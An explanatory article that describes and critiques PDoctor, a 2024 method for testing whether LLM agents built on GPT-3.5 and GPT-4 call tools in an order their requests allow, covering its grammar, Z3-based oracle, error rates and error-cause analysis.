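# PDoctor: a method for testing how LLM agents plan

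## What is a planning error in an LLM agent?

PDoctor is an automated method for testing agents built on large language models (LLMs). It checks whether an agent given several tasks does them in an order that the user's request allows. Zhenlan Ji, Daoyuan Wu, Pingchuan Ma, Zongjie Li and Shuai Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described the method in a preprint, *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs*, published on 27 April 2024. They applied it to agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. Wang's group works on software testing and AI security, and Wang's publications range from tests of compilers, debuggers and physics simulators to studies of attacks on language models. The group tested agents much as one would test compilers, by generating many inputs and looking for wrong outputs.

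### An agent at work

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with a set of tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search or a command that restarts a server. The model's only information about each tool is its name, its description and the inputs it takes. The model chooses a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In the current version of LangChain, a popular software library for building agents, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools.

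Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for the current speed of a network and, if the speed is zero, for help fixing it. The agent has four tools: a speed test, a status check, a diagnosis tool that needs an error code, and a tool that restarts the DHCP service (which hands out addresses to the devices on a network). The agent runs the speed test and gets 0 Mbps. It then runs the status check, which reports that the network is down with error code 1. It passes the 1 to the diagnosis tool, which reports that the DHCP server is down and needs a restart. The agent restarts it and stops.

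This task requires three abilities, and an agent can fail at any of them. Understanding means working out what the user wants, which here is a measurement, plus a repair only if the measurement is zero. An agent that started repairing a healthy network would have misunderstood the request. Planning means breaking the job into steps, ordering them and keeping whatever later steps need, such as the error code. An agent that tried to diagnose the fault before it had the code would have planned badly. Acting means calling the chosen tool properly, with a name that exists and an input of the right type.

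Ji and colleagues depict understanding, planning and acting as three modules, following a common diagram of agent design, but a single LLM does all three, so there is no separate planner to test. Measuring planning therefore requires requests designed so that the LLM's ability to understand and act has little effect on the result.

### From planning problem to planning error

The study starts from the standard definition in the planning literature. It assumes a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a transition function *f* that gives, for any state and any action, the state that follows. A planning problem adds a starting state *s*₀ and a goal state, written here simply as *goal*. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ that leads from the start to the goal:

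*f*( … *f*( *f*(*s*₀, *a*₁), *a*₂) … , *a*ₙ) = *goal*

In the network example, the initial state is the moment the agent starts on the request, each tool call is an action, and the goal is a state in which the agent has measured the speed and the network works again.

Under this definition, only the end point matters, but users often also care how the agent gets there. For example, they may want the status check done before the diagnosis, or a task finished by three in the afternoon. Ji and colleagues call these conditions constraints and include them in the goal, so the agent reaches the goal when it has completed every task and satisfied every constraint in the request. A state therefore has to record both what the agent did and in what order.

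PDoctor defines a plan as erroneous if its execution violates the constraints that follow from the user's request. Only the tool calls count, so an agent makes an error if it writes out a correct order but then calls the tools in an order that violates the constraints. Muddled written reasoning is not an error if the calls happen to fall in an allowed order.

The definition is also narrower than everyday usage. A wasteful plan does not count as an error, and neither does a plan that any sensible person would object to, provided the request did not rule it out. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have a natural order that nobody would bother to state, and that a generated request might contradict it. They assume this is rare and leave such cases to future work.

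### Why the errors might matter

Ji and colleagues give two main reasons for studying planning errors. First, they describe the agent's chain of actions as an "error amplifier", in which a small early mistake affects each later step and can end in outright failure. Second, some actions cannot be undone. In their example, an agent managing a chemical synthesis with a wrong plan fails to make the product and uses up reagents that may be expensive. They add that companies were already selling agents for healthcare, personal assistance and financial services.

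They offer this as motivation, based on their own observations and daily use of agents, and cite no record of accidents. The point about irreversible actions hardly needs such a record. The claim that the loop amplifies errors is more debatable, since feeding results back to the model also gives it chances to notice a mistake and change course. That was a large part of the case for building agents this way. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a Google model answer questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages. The model reasoned from memory in one condition and could look things up as it went in the other. In the 50 failed attempts they read from each condition, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with lookup.

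The same failures also give some support to the idea that agents amplify errors. Of the failures with lookup, 47% were reasoning errors, a category that included getting stuck repeating earlier steps. Another 23% began with a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover. Feedback from tools therefore removed one kind of error but left the agent exposed to another, in which a bad step disrupts later ones. The evidence is limited to fifty failures from one model on one set of questions, and the tasks involved lookup rather than scheduling.

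### The oracle problem

To find thousands of errors, a tester needs a rule that decides whether each of the agent's results is correct without a person reading it. Software engineers call such a rule a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978. For a program that squares its input, the oracle simply checks that the output equals the input times itself. Most software has no description of correct behaviour detailed enough to check automatically. This is called the oracle problem, and Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a person usually has to judge the output instead.

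Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle misses some errors, while an incomplete one reports errors where there are none, which inflates the error rate in a study of agents. For this reason, the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats checking the oracle as part of the testing problem.

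*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the oracle problem "especially acute" for agents because the same request can produce different responses on different runs, all of them acceptable. A common shortcut in language research is to score a system's text by how closely it resembles one reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

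Ji and colleagues reject both measures because such scores can be biased or require a lot of computation and, more fundamentally, because resemblance is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a request names a speed test, a status check and a diagnosis, and requires the diagnosis to come last. Two of the six possible orders are correct, and the reference answer is speed test, status check, diagnosis. An agent that swaps the first two tasks still satisfies the request, but one that swaps the last two does not. Both answers contain all the right words and differ from the reference by a single swap, so a score based on resemblance can barely distinguish them. With five tasks and only one constraint, on the order of two of them, 60 of the 120 possible orders are correct, and a single reference answer represents those 60 very poorly.

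Grading only the final result does not help much either. An agent can report that everything is done even though it did things in the wrong order. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists wrong ordering and irreversible side effects among the failures that such grading misses. A second LLM can instead read the agent's steps and judge them. However, the same paper cites a 2025 benchmark that checked such judges against experts' labels of agents' runs, and none did well across all types of task.

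PDoctor generates the constraints and the wording of each request together, so the rule for marking the answer exists before the agent sees the request. This avoids having to decide what would count as a good answer to an existing request. The check is exact, but it only works for requests that PDoctor generates.

Before PDoctor, researchers had already checked plans written by LLMs against formal descriptions of a planning problem, a practice that *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) calls established. Ji and colleagues' description of their work as the first in this direction therefore needs some qualification. PDoctor is newer in that it tests a sequence of tool calls, whereas earlier studies graded a plan written as text.

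### Three choices that frame the study

Ji and colleagues aim to test only planning. They argue that understanding and acting had already received plenty of attention, since many studies had measured how well LLMs comprehend text, OpenAI had trained its models to call functions, and a benchmark called MetaTool tested how agents use tools. So they keep the language of the requests fairly simple and match every task to exactly one tool with the same name. The agent never has to work out that fixing a network means a check, then a diagnosis, then a restart. They leave out this kind of decomposition because they think it depends mostly on knowledge of the field, which a developer can supply in the instructions.

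This excludes much of what most people would call planning, including the most impressive part of the network example. The agent only has to put named tasks in order and, in a harder version of the test, fit them into a day. Ji and colleagues hold that any failure under these conditions is a failure of planning alone, but their own results give some reason to doubt this.

For each test case, PDoctor generates both a request and a set of stand-in tools. An agent's plan exists only in the calls it makes, so each test case has to include tools for the agent to call.

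Finally, PDoctor uses only valid requests. It excludes overlong, broken or confusing text, because an LLM may well respond to such input with nonsense, which would reveal little about planning in normal use. It also ensures that the constraints in a request can all hold at once, so that an agent cannot fail merely because the task was impossible. PDoctor therefore does not test whether an agent would notice an impossible request and refuse it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* does include unsolvable tasks.

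### The three agent frameworks

An agent framework is the software around the model that determines what instructions the model receives and how it calls tools. Ji and colleagues tested three frameworks, each with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, and built all six agents with LangChain.

ReAct takes its name from the 2022 paper by Yao and colleagues. The model alternates between thoughts, which are free text and change nothing outside the model, and actions, which call a tool and return an observation. In the original experiments, the model learned this pattern from one to six worked examples in its prompt. In LangChain's *create_react_agent*, the prompt lists the tools and gives a format with lines for the thought, the action and the action's input. The model writes in that format, and the software reads the tool's name from the text. By default, the software stops the model at the word "Observation:"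 so that the model cannot make up the tool's result. If the model strays from the format, the call can fail even when it chose the right tool.

OpenAI Tools, the second framework, relies on a feature called function calling. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI announced models it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to recognise when a function is needed and return the inputs for it in a structured data format called JSON. The developer describes the functions, and the model returns its calls in this format, so the software no longer has to extract them from running text.

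OpenAI Assistant also uses function calling. It runs on the Assistants API, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, on the same day as the two model versions that the study used. The service stored the conversation on OpenAI's side and managed its length, but according to Ji and colleagues, developers could not supply their own prompt template or set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For the other two frameworks, the researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the agents as repeatable as possible.

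The comparison between frameworks is therefore less even than it looks. ReAct was also at a disadvantage because LangChain's *Agent Types* guidance recommended it for "a simpler model". For OpenAI models from the November 2023 versions onwards, which the study used, the guidance recommended OpenAI Tools. It warned that using an agent type with the wrong kind of model would probably give worse results.

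None of the three is a current choice for new software. LangChain now describes its ReAct function as older and poorly suited to production, and it keeps *create_openai_tools_agent* in a package for legacy code. OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*, so nobody can now repeat that third of the experiment as Ji and colleagues ran it.

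## How does PDoctor write a test and check the answer?

PDoctor can test any agent that accepts an English request and a set of tools, so its tests are not tied to any one of these frameworks. It writes each request in two stages. First it builds a skeleton, an abstract form of the request in which the tasks are only labels such as *a*₁ and *a*₂, and derives the constraints from it. Then it replaces the labels and grammatical symbols with words. Because the constraints come from the skeleton, no program has to extract them from the finished English.

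### A grammar of before and after

If two tasks cannot run at the same time, one must come before the other. Ji and colleagues therefore reduce every request to statements of the form "A comes before B" or "A comes after B", and their grammar produces only sentences that express this kind of order.

The grammar expands a paragraph into one or more sentences, and each sentence into one or more clauses, joined by a semicolon or a word such as "and", "but" or "whereas". Each clause orders some tasks relative to others, using a verb ("diagnosis comes after the status check"), a preposition ("diagnosis happens after the status check") or a conjunction between two smaller clauses ("diagnosis happens after the status check occurs"). The parts can also change places, as in "after the status check, diagnosis happens". A relative clause can add a constraint, as in "diagnosis comes after the status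 check, which precedes the speed test". Leaving aside how many tasks a clause names, the grammar has 340 options for expanding its symbols.

The logic is much simpler than the wording. Whether the constraints are joined by "and", "but" or "whereas", they must all hold at once. The grammar has no rule for "or" or "if", or for requiring one task to follow another immediately. For example, it could not produce the earlier request for a repair only if the network speed is zero.

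### Keeping the request possible

Sentences written at random can contradict each other. One might put A before B, another B before C, and a third C before A. PDoctor prevents this by adding one sentence at a time and testing the whole set of constraints after each addition.

The procedure takes a set of tasks, a maximum number of sentences and a maximum number of attempts per sentence. PDoctor generates a sentence, derives its constraints and provisionally adds them to those it already has. Z3, a constraint solver, then checks whether any assignment of values makes all the constraints true. If so, PDoctor keeps the sentence; otherwise, it discards the sentence and tries another. If it runs out of attempts, it stops and returns the sentences collected so far.

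In Z3, each task is an integer giving its place in the order. If *a*₁ is the diagnosis and *a*₂ the status check, "network diagnosis comes after network status check" becomes *a*₁ > *a*₂. Comparisons like this contradict each other only when they form a loop, as in the example of A, B and C. A much simpler program than Z3 could detect such loops. A general solver is more useful in the extended test, where the constraints include deadlines and durations.

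The solver, Z3, takes very little time. In the first experiment, each request had three to five tasks, one to seven clauses and two to ten constraints. PDoctor called Z3 more than 110 times per request on average, so it must either discard many candidate sentences or call the solver while writing each one. These calls took about 0.03 seconds in total, and writing the whole request took about 0.07 seconds. The slowest agent then took an average of 32 seconds to carry out the request.

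### Filling in the words

PDoctor has an average of seven alternatives for each grammatical symbol. The neutral verb can be "happen", "occur" or "be executed", and the preposition that means "after" can be "after", "behind" or "later than". Some of these make odd English, such as a diagnosis that happens "behind" a status check. An agent that misreads such a sentence is making a language error rather than a planning error.

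To get task names, Ji and colleagues asked an LLM to list 50 typical jobs across various industries, then 20 activities for each job that a person might need to do in a day, worded as noun phrases. All the tasks in a request come from the same job, which is the request's topic. PDoctor can therefore change a request about a teacher's day into one about an electrician's day while keeping the same constraints, which later helps in finding the causes of errors. Because the LLM supplies only names, a poor answer can make a request sound strange but cannot change which task orders PDoctor accepts.

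### Tools that only keep a log

A plan written as text is hard to extract when the LLM ignores the required format or adds irrelevant material, so Ji and colleagues record the agent's calls instead.

For every task in the request, PDoctor creates a mock tool whose name and description match the task. For example, when the agent calls the tool for network diagnosis, the tool writes that task's label to a log file and returns the message "Network diagnosis has been done", although no diagnosis takes place. The agent can't detect this because it never sees the code inside a tool. The request begins with fixed instructions to carry out all the tasks one by one, each only once, in an order that meets the requirement.

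These tools always return a success message and nothing else, so the agent learns nothing new from calling them and could decide the entire order before making its first call. The basic version therefore tests whether an agent can solve an ordering puzzle and carry out the solution, but not whether it can change a plan when something unexpected happens.

### Checking the log against the constraints

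In the earlier request, a diagnosis (*a*₂) must follow both a status check (*a*₁) and a speed test (*a*₃). The finished sentence is "Network diagnosis comes after network status check and network speed test," and the constraints are *a*₂ > *a*₁ and *a*₂ > *a*₃.

After the agent stops, PDoctor reads the log and gives each variable the position of its task. It then evaluates the constraints with those numbers, and a single false comparison makes the plan erroneous. There are six possible orders:

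| Order of calls | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | Fails: diagnosis precedes speed test |
| *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃ | 2 | 1 | 3 | Fails: diagnosis precedes both |
| *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 | Fails: diagnosis precedes both |
| *a*₃, *a*₁, *a*₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 | Passes |
| *a*₃, *a*₂, *a*₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | Fails: diagnosis precedes status check |

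Ji and colleagues use the same constraints in their example but misprint the log. They give the order of calls as *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and then assign the values 1, 3 and 2, which belong to the order *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₂. They describe the plan in the second row as correct, but the order they print is the one in the first row, which fails.

The comparisons only make sense if every task appears in the log, so forgotten tasks need a separate check. Ji and colleagues inspect the agent's chain of calls to find forgotten tasks and calls to tools that do not exist.

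An agent that ignored the requirement and called the three tools in random order would pass a third of the time. This rate varies widely between requests. With two tasks, any constraint rules out one of the two possible orders, so guessing succeeds half the time. Guessing can also succeed half the time with five tasks, but only once in 120 if the constraints fix the complete sequence. Z3 guarantees only that at least one correct order exists, so the number of tasks is only a rough guide to a request's difficulty.

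### Adding a clock

In the network example, the agent had to react to each result and remember an error code. Ji and colleagues wanted their tests to include some of these demands, so they built an extended version in which the agent schedules its tasks within a day.

A clause can now refer to a time of day as well as to another task. Each mock tool takes a start time, a whole number from 0 to 23, and returns the number of hours the task took. Before running a task, the agent has no information about its length except that it takes at least an hour. If the agent detects that it has already broken the requirement, it must ask for a restart and begin again with a better plan. The constraints use two variables for each task, one for its start and one for its end.

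The example in the paper includes the sentence "Network diagnosis comes before network speed test, which occurs before 15:00." A second sentence says that the diagnosis should take place after 10:00. The diagnosis turns out to take two hours and the speed test one. Written out, the constraints are:

- diagnosis start ≥ 10
- diagnosis end − diagnosis start = 2
- diagnosis end ≤ speed test start
- speed test end − speed test start = 1
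- speed test end ≤ 15

The easiest way to solve them is to work back from the deadline. The speed test takes an hour and must end by 15:00, so it must start by 14:00. The diagnosis takes two hours and must finish before the speed test starts, so it must start by 12:00. It can therefore start at 10:00, 11:00 or 12:00, which leaves three, two or one possible starting hours for the speed test, for a total of six valid schedules. An agent that picked both starting hours at random would find a valid schedule about 1% of the time, since there are 576 combinations.

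Suppose the agent starts the diagnosis at 14:00. It can't tell from the request that this is too late. The tool's output then shows that the task took two hours, so it is now 16:00 and the speed test has missed its deadline. The agent must ask for a restart, and on the second attempt it knows how long the diagnosis takes. Starting at 13:00 would also fail, because the diagnosis would end at 15:00 and the speed test, like every task, takes at least an hour.

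An agent can also avoid the problem by starting each task as early as the request allows. It then runs the diagnosis from 10:00 to 12:00 and the speed test from 12:00 to 13:00, and never needs a restart. The extended version gives an agent occasion to revise its plan, but a cautious first plan is enough in a case like this.

### Why an LLM does not write the requests

An LLM could write more natural requests than this grammar does, and Ji and colleagues tried using one. They gave GPT-4 a set of constraints and the name of each task, asked it to write the request, and checked by hand whether the text matched the constraints. They ran ten trials for each number of tasks from two to five. Every request matched with two or three tasks, 80% matched with four, and none matched with five.

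A mismatch would make PDoctor judge the agent by constraints that weren't in the request, and so record GPT-4's mistake as the agent's. Ji and colleagues also considered making small changes to existing texts, but concluded that such changes are too superficial to produce varied tests.

Ten trials per size is a small sample, but a fall from eight matches to none is unlikely to be chance. These results don't show whether LLMs in general are unfit for the job or whether GPT-4 had too much to translate at once. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, had more success with a later model, GPT-4o, on a related problem. They started from logical formulas averaging about 20 clauses and had the model invent a story for each, then translate the formula clause by clause. An LLM compared each puzzle with its formula. Next, an LLM translated the story back into logic, and a solver checked whether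 the original and the translation were both solvable or both unsolvable. The researchers dropped puzzles that failed either check.

Wei and colleagues checked 100 of the finished puzzles by hand and found that clauses were translated accurately 97% of the time. In one of the errors, the formula required that Dr. Brown either not have project 0 or have project 1. GPT-4o turned this into a fluent sentence that states a different rule: if Dr. Brown is *not* assigned project 0, then Dr. Brown is assigned project 1.

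Translating in the other direction, from ordinary requests to constraints, would let a solver check or repair the plans of agents in daily use. Ji and colleagues considered this in 2024 but judged that the necessary methods were still at an early stage. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and into logic again. Z3 then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they aren't, some meaning changed along the way, but equivalence doesn't prove that the translation is faithful, because both formulas can be wrong in the same way.

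*MANTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to tests for agents. It uses a written manual and descriptions of the tools to generate a model of the procedure and, independently, a set of checks on the agent's actions. A solver then tests whether the two are consistent. Unlike PDoctor, such methods can handle text that people wrote for their own purposes, but their checks depend on an LLM interpreting that text correctly.

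### Where the oracle can be wrong

PDoctor's constraints follow exactly from the skeleton, but the agent receives only the English text, which can be ambiguous. In the scheduling example, the text says the speed test "occurs before 15:00". PDoctor's constraints require the test to *end* by 15:00, but an agent might reasonably read the text as requiring it only to *start* before then. The 1996 thesis *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases* offers some support for PDoctor's reading, because it treats "before" plus a time as requiring completion by that time for activities with a natural end point.

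In the paper's example, the two readings happen to agree because the last whole hour before 15:00 is 14:00, and a one-hour test that starts then ends exactly on the deadline. If the speed test took two hours, starting at 14:00 would satisfy one reading but not the other, and PDoctor would record an error even though the agent had only interpreted the instruction differently. Relative clauses carry a similar risk because the grammar allows one to follow a list of tasks, and a reader may take "which" to mean the whole list or only the last task.

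A more serious difficulty is that a request may conflict with the natural order of its tasks, as Ji and colleagues concede. Because all the tasks in a request come from one person's working day, some are likely to be related. One of PDoctor's tasks, for example, is applying hair colour. If the same list included rinsing the colour out, a random request could require the rinse first. An agent that applied the colour first would then fail the test, even though a hairdresser would use the same order. Arguably, an agent should follow an explicit instruction over common sense, but then the test measures obedience to a strange instruction as well as planning. Ji and colleagues do not estimate how often such conflicts occur.

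A later paper, *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests a way to find some of them. It looked for unwritten rules that customer-service agents should follow. Some came from the tools' definitions. For example, if one tool needs an input that only another tool can provide, the other must run first. PDoctor's basic mock tools take no inputs, so they offer no such clues. Other rules came from an LLM's general knowledge of the field, including checks and confirmations that should precede an action. Human reviewers found all the rules from tool definitions correct, but only 80.6% of those from general knowledge.

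About one rule in five is wrong, so general knowledge is a poor oracle on its own, and Quan and colleagues reviewed every run by hand before counting a violation as a bug. PDoctor could still use the same rules to filter its requests. A false rule would then only make PDoctor discard a usable request, which it can replace in less than a tenth of a second. The filter would still miss any conflicts that the LLM failed to notice.

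## How often did the agents plan wrongly, and what caused the errors?

These results all come from the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Ji and colleagues first counted errors on requests with three to five tasks. They then added tasks until the agents mostly failed, and repeated this test with time constraints. They also used PDoctor to look for the causes of a sample of the errors.

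### An hour of testing per agent

Each of the six agents spent 60 minutes on randomly generated requests, with a limit of 180 seconds and 50 rounds of its loop per request. The researchers chose three to five tasks to match earlier tests of LLMs on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks.

| Model | Framework | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ReAct | 843 | 519 | 61.6% |
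| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI Tools | 1,168 | 635 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI Assistant | 327 | 179 | 54.7% |
| GPT-4 | ReAct | 160 | 47 | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI Tools | 144 | 32 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI Assistant | 111 | 40 | 36.0% |

Ji and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered the error rate by 48.5% on average. This figure is the average of three relative reductions, including a 59% reduction with OpenAI Tools, where the rate fell from 54% to 22%. In absolute terms, the average error rate fell by about 28 percentage points, from 57% to 29%.

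The GPT-3.5 agents planned better than chance, but even the best of them failed more than half the time. Every request had at least two constraints, and a random order satisfies two different constraints at most a third of the time. An agent that ignored the constraints would therefore fail at least 67% of requests, and more when there were more constraints.

Each agent had an hour rather than a fixed number of requests, so the slower GPT-4 agents completed far fewer requests, and their error rates are uncertain by roughly seven to nine percentage points either way. The paper recommends OpenAI Tools as the best framework with both models, but its lead over ReAct with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, and its lead over OpenAI Assistant with GPT-3.5 is less than half a percentage point.

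### More tasks

In the second experiment, each agent received 1,600 requests, each containing two to nine tasks. The number of requests for each task count grew with the number of possible pairs of tasks, up to a cap of 300. There were 20 requests with two tasks, 60 with three, 120 with four, 200 with five, and 300 for each task count from six to nine.

Ji and colleagues considered an agent to have reached its limit when its success rate fell below 20%, which they put at four tasks for GPT-3.5 and eight for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's success rate dropped sharply beyond three tasks, while GPT-4's declined gradually. Larger requests have more possible task orders (24 for four tasks and 40,320 for eight), but they are also longer and contain more constraints, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences made them harder.

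The limit of four tasks is approximate. For GPT-3.5 with OpenAI Tools, the paper classifies 99.54% of the errors within the limit as wrong order and 0.46% as forgotten tasks. Those percentages are possible only with at least 216 errors, but the agent received only 200 requests with four tasks or fewer. Unless the researchers used additional runs, they must have counted some requests with more than four tasks as within the limit.

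Putting tasks in the wrong order accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the errors within the agents' limits. None of the agents ran out of time, and failed tool calls never exceeded 1.6% of errors. Forgotten tasks were an exception only for ReAct with GPT-3.5, where they made up 8% of errors. Ji and colleagues suggest that ReAct's long prompt caused the model to omit some tasks, but they did not test this by shortening the prompt.

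### Adding the clock

The extended tests, in which tasks take time and the agent must give each one a start time, were much harder. Every agent reached its limit by five tasks. All the GPT-3.5 agents had success rates below 20% with three tasks, and ReAct with GPT-3.5 failed even with two. GPT-4 did relatively well with up to four tasks when used with OpenAI Tools and OpenAI Assistant, but with ReAct its success rate stayed below 50% regardless of the number of tasks.

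The kinds of error changed too. A wrong start time here means that the agent started a task before the previous one had ended.

| Agent | Wrong order | Wrong start time | Failed tool call | Forgotten task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI Tools | 28.6% | 64.3% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI Assistant | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ReAct | 33.3% | 2.2% | 64.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4, OpenAI Tools | 66.0% | 27.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
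| GPT-4, OpenAI Assistant | 64.3% | 33.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The percentages in the GPT-3.5 rows may be based on very few errors. Those for OpenAI Tools are consistent with a total of 14 errors, which is plausible because each agent received only 20 requests with two tasks.

Almost two thirds of the errors ReAct made with GPT-4 were failed tool calls, according to Ji and colleagues' figures. This contradicts their statement that wrong order remained the main error for all the GPT-4 agents. ReAct's text-based calls now needed a start time as well as a name. The researchers recommend GPT-4 with OpenAI Tools or OpenAI Assistant for problems of this kind, although after the basic tests they had suggested ReAct with GPT-4 for complex tasks.

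The researchers' example of a wrong start time is also less clear-cut. An agent working through a hairdresser's day ran one task from 10:00 to 12:00 and then called the tool for applying hair colour with a start time of 8:00. The researchers acknowledge that the plan would be correct if the tasks were sorted by start time, but it counts as an error because the request says to carry out the tasks one by one in the correct order. An agent that had found a valid schedule could make this mistake if it thought it could enter the tasks in any order, as in a diary.

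### How PDoctor assigns a cause

PDoctor looks for the causes of errors through a procedure the paper calls error dissection. It takes a request that the agent failed and changes one feature at a time. It keeps the constraints the same so it can check every new version by the same rule.

1. PDoctor gives the agent the identical request three more times. If any attempt succeeds, it records the cause as chance.
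2. It replaces words with alternatives, such as "occur" for "happen", up to *K* times. If the agent succeeds with any version, the recorded cause is the choice of words.
3. It changes the occupation, for example from waiter to electrician, up to *K* times. A success here makes the occupation the cause.
4. It writes new sentences that express the same constraints. If the agent now succeeds, the cause is the sentence structure. Otherwise, it is the constraints themselves.

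The paper gives no value for *K*. Its pseudocode, read literally, stops after a single attempt in step 4, even though that step is inside a loop of *K* attempts. Step 2 returns a new set of tools along with the new request, so it may replace task names as well as verbs and prepositions.

Ji and colleagues applied the procedure to 100 randomly chosen errors per agent. They left GPT-3.5 out of the extended analysis because it performed so badly.

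| Tests | Agent | Chance | Words | Occupation | Sentences | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-3.5, ReAct | 19% | 50% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Basic | GPT-3.5, OpenAI Tools | 8% | 42% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Basic | GPT-3.5, OpenAI Assistant | 27% | 28% | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| Basic | GPT-4, ReAct | 19% | 44% | 14% | 18% | 5% |
| Basic | GPT-4, OpenAI Tools | 15% | 37% | 23% | 17% | 8% |
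| Basic | GPT-4, OpenAI Assistant | 28% | 30% | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| Extended | GPT-4, ReAct | 8% | 22% | 11% | 14% | 45% |
| Extended | GPT-4, OpenAI Tools | 25% | 32% | 12% | 8% | 23% |
| Extended | GPT-4, OpenAI Assistant | 23% | 22% | 11% | 5% | 39% |

In the basic tests, the choice of words was the most common cause of planning errors for every agent. In the extended tests, constraints were the most common cause for two of the three agents. The researchers think this is because the agents had to revise their plans and handle several kinds of requirement at once.

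The researchers also conclude that the framework affects the causes more than the model does, since the two models gave similar results within each framework. The limited data are consistent with this. The shares of errors caused by word choice differ by at most six points between models, which is within the margin of about ten points for a share near 50% of 100 errors. However, OpenAI Assistant was the only framework in which the researchers couldn't set the temperature to 0, and they attribute its high share of chance errors to this. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI Tools had just as high a share in the extended tests with the temperature at 0.

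The results for individual occupations are weaker still. Waiting tables caused the most errors for GPT-3.5, with six, and graphic design the most for GPT-4, with five. Ji and colleagues suggest that the models may be unfamiliar with some occupations. They found no errors for 19 of the 50 occupations with GPT-3.5 and 16 with GPT-4, but chance could explain this. The table of causes implies only 55 occupation errors for GPT-3.5 and 51 for GPT-4, and scattering that many at random over 50 occupations would leave about 17 with none. Some clustering at the top may be real, since each model had at least five occupations with four or more errors and chance would usually produce about one. But unfamiliarity is only one possible reason. Some requests may have contradicted the natural order of an occupation's tasks, and changing the occupation would remove that conflict too.

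### When luck looks like a cause

PDoctor has an advantage over many explanations of agent failures because it runs the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers commonly read finished transcripts and label what went wrong, which can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They argue that a causal claim needs an experiment in which the agent runs again with the suspected cause changed, alongside an unchanged control. Their proposal concerns the record of earlier steps that an agent sees, but the same logic applies to the wording of a request. PDoctor's control is weak, however, because it consists of only three repeats.

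Suppose an agent fails a particular request 80% of the time, whatever the wording. It will fail all three repeats 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If *K* is five, PDoctor then tries five new wordings, and at least one succeeds by luck 67% of the time. PDoctor would therefore wrongly attribute about a third of these errors to the wording.

Luck alone could explain the published figures only if *K*, the number of new wordings tried per error, was large enough. For ReAct with GPT-3.5, repeating the same prompt three times removed 19 of the 100 errors, a success rate of about 7% per attempt. New wordings then removed 50 of the remaining 81. Removing that many at the 7% rate would take about 14 attempts per error. If *K* was 14, rewording the prompt helped no more than repeating it. If *K* was three, each new wording succeeded about 27% of the time, four times as often as a repeat, so the wording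 clearly mattered.

The same calculation for the other basic tests gives about five attempts for OpenAI Assistant with either model, and roughly 10 to 22 for the other agents. These are probably underestimates, because requests that survive three repeats tend to be harder. A *K* of ten or more seems unlikely because the study capped its samples to save on OpenAI's fees. So the words probably affected the agents using ReAct and OpenAI Tools, while luck could explain the results for OpenAI Assistant.

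Evidence from other studies is mixed. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 250 puzzles about the order of three objects, ten times each, at temperature 0. It solved 89% of the puzzles at least once but only 75% every time. In a typical run it missed 18%, but it solved about two fifths of those in another run. The PDoctor study attributed only 8% to 27% of GPT-3.5's errors to chance, so its three repeats may well have missed some chance errors.

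Agents have more opportunities to diverge, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In one of their programming tasks, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (fragments of text). One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The runs then searched different parts of the code, and only the second solved the task.

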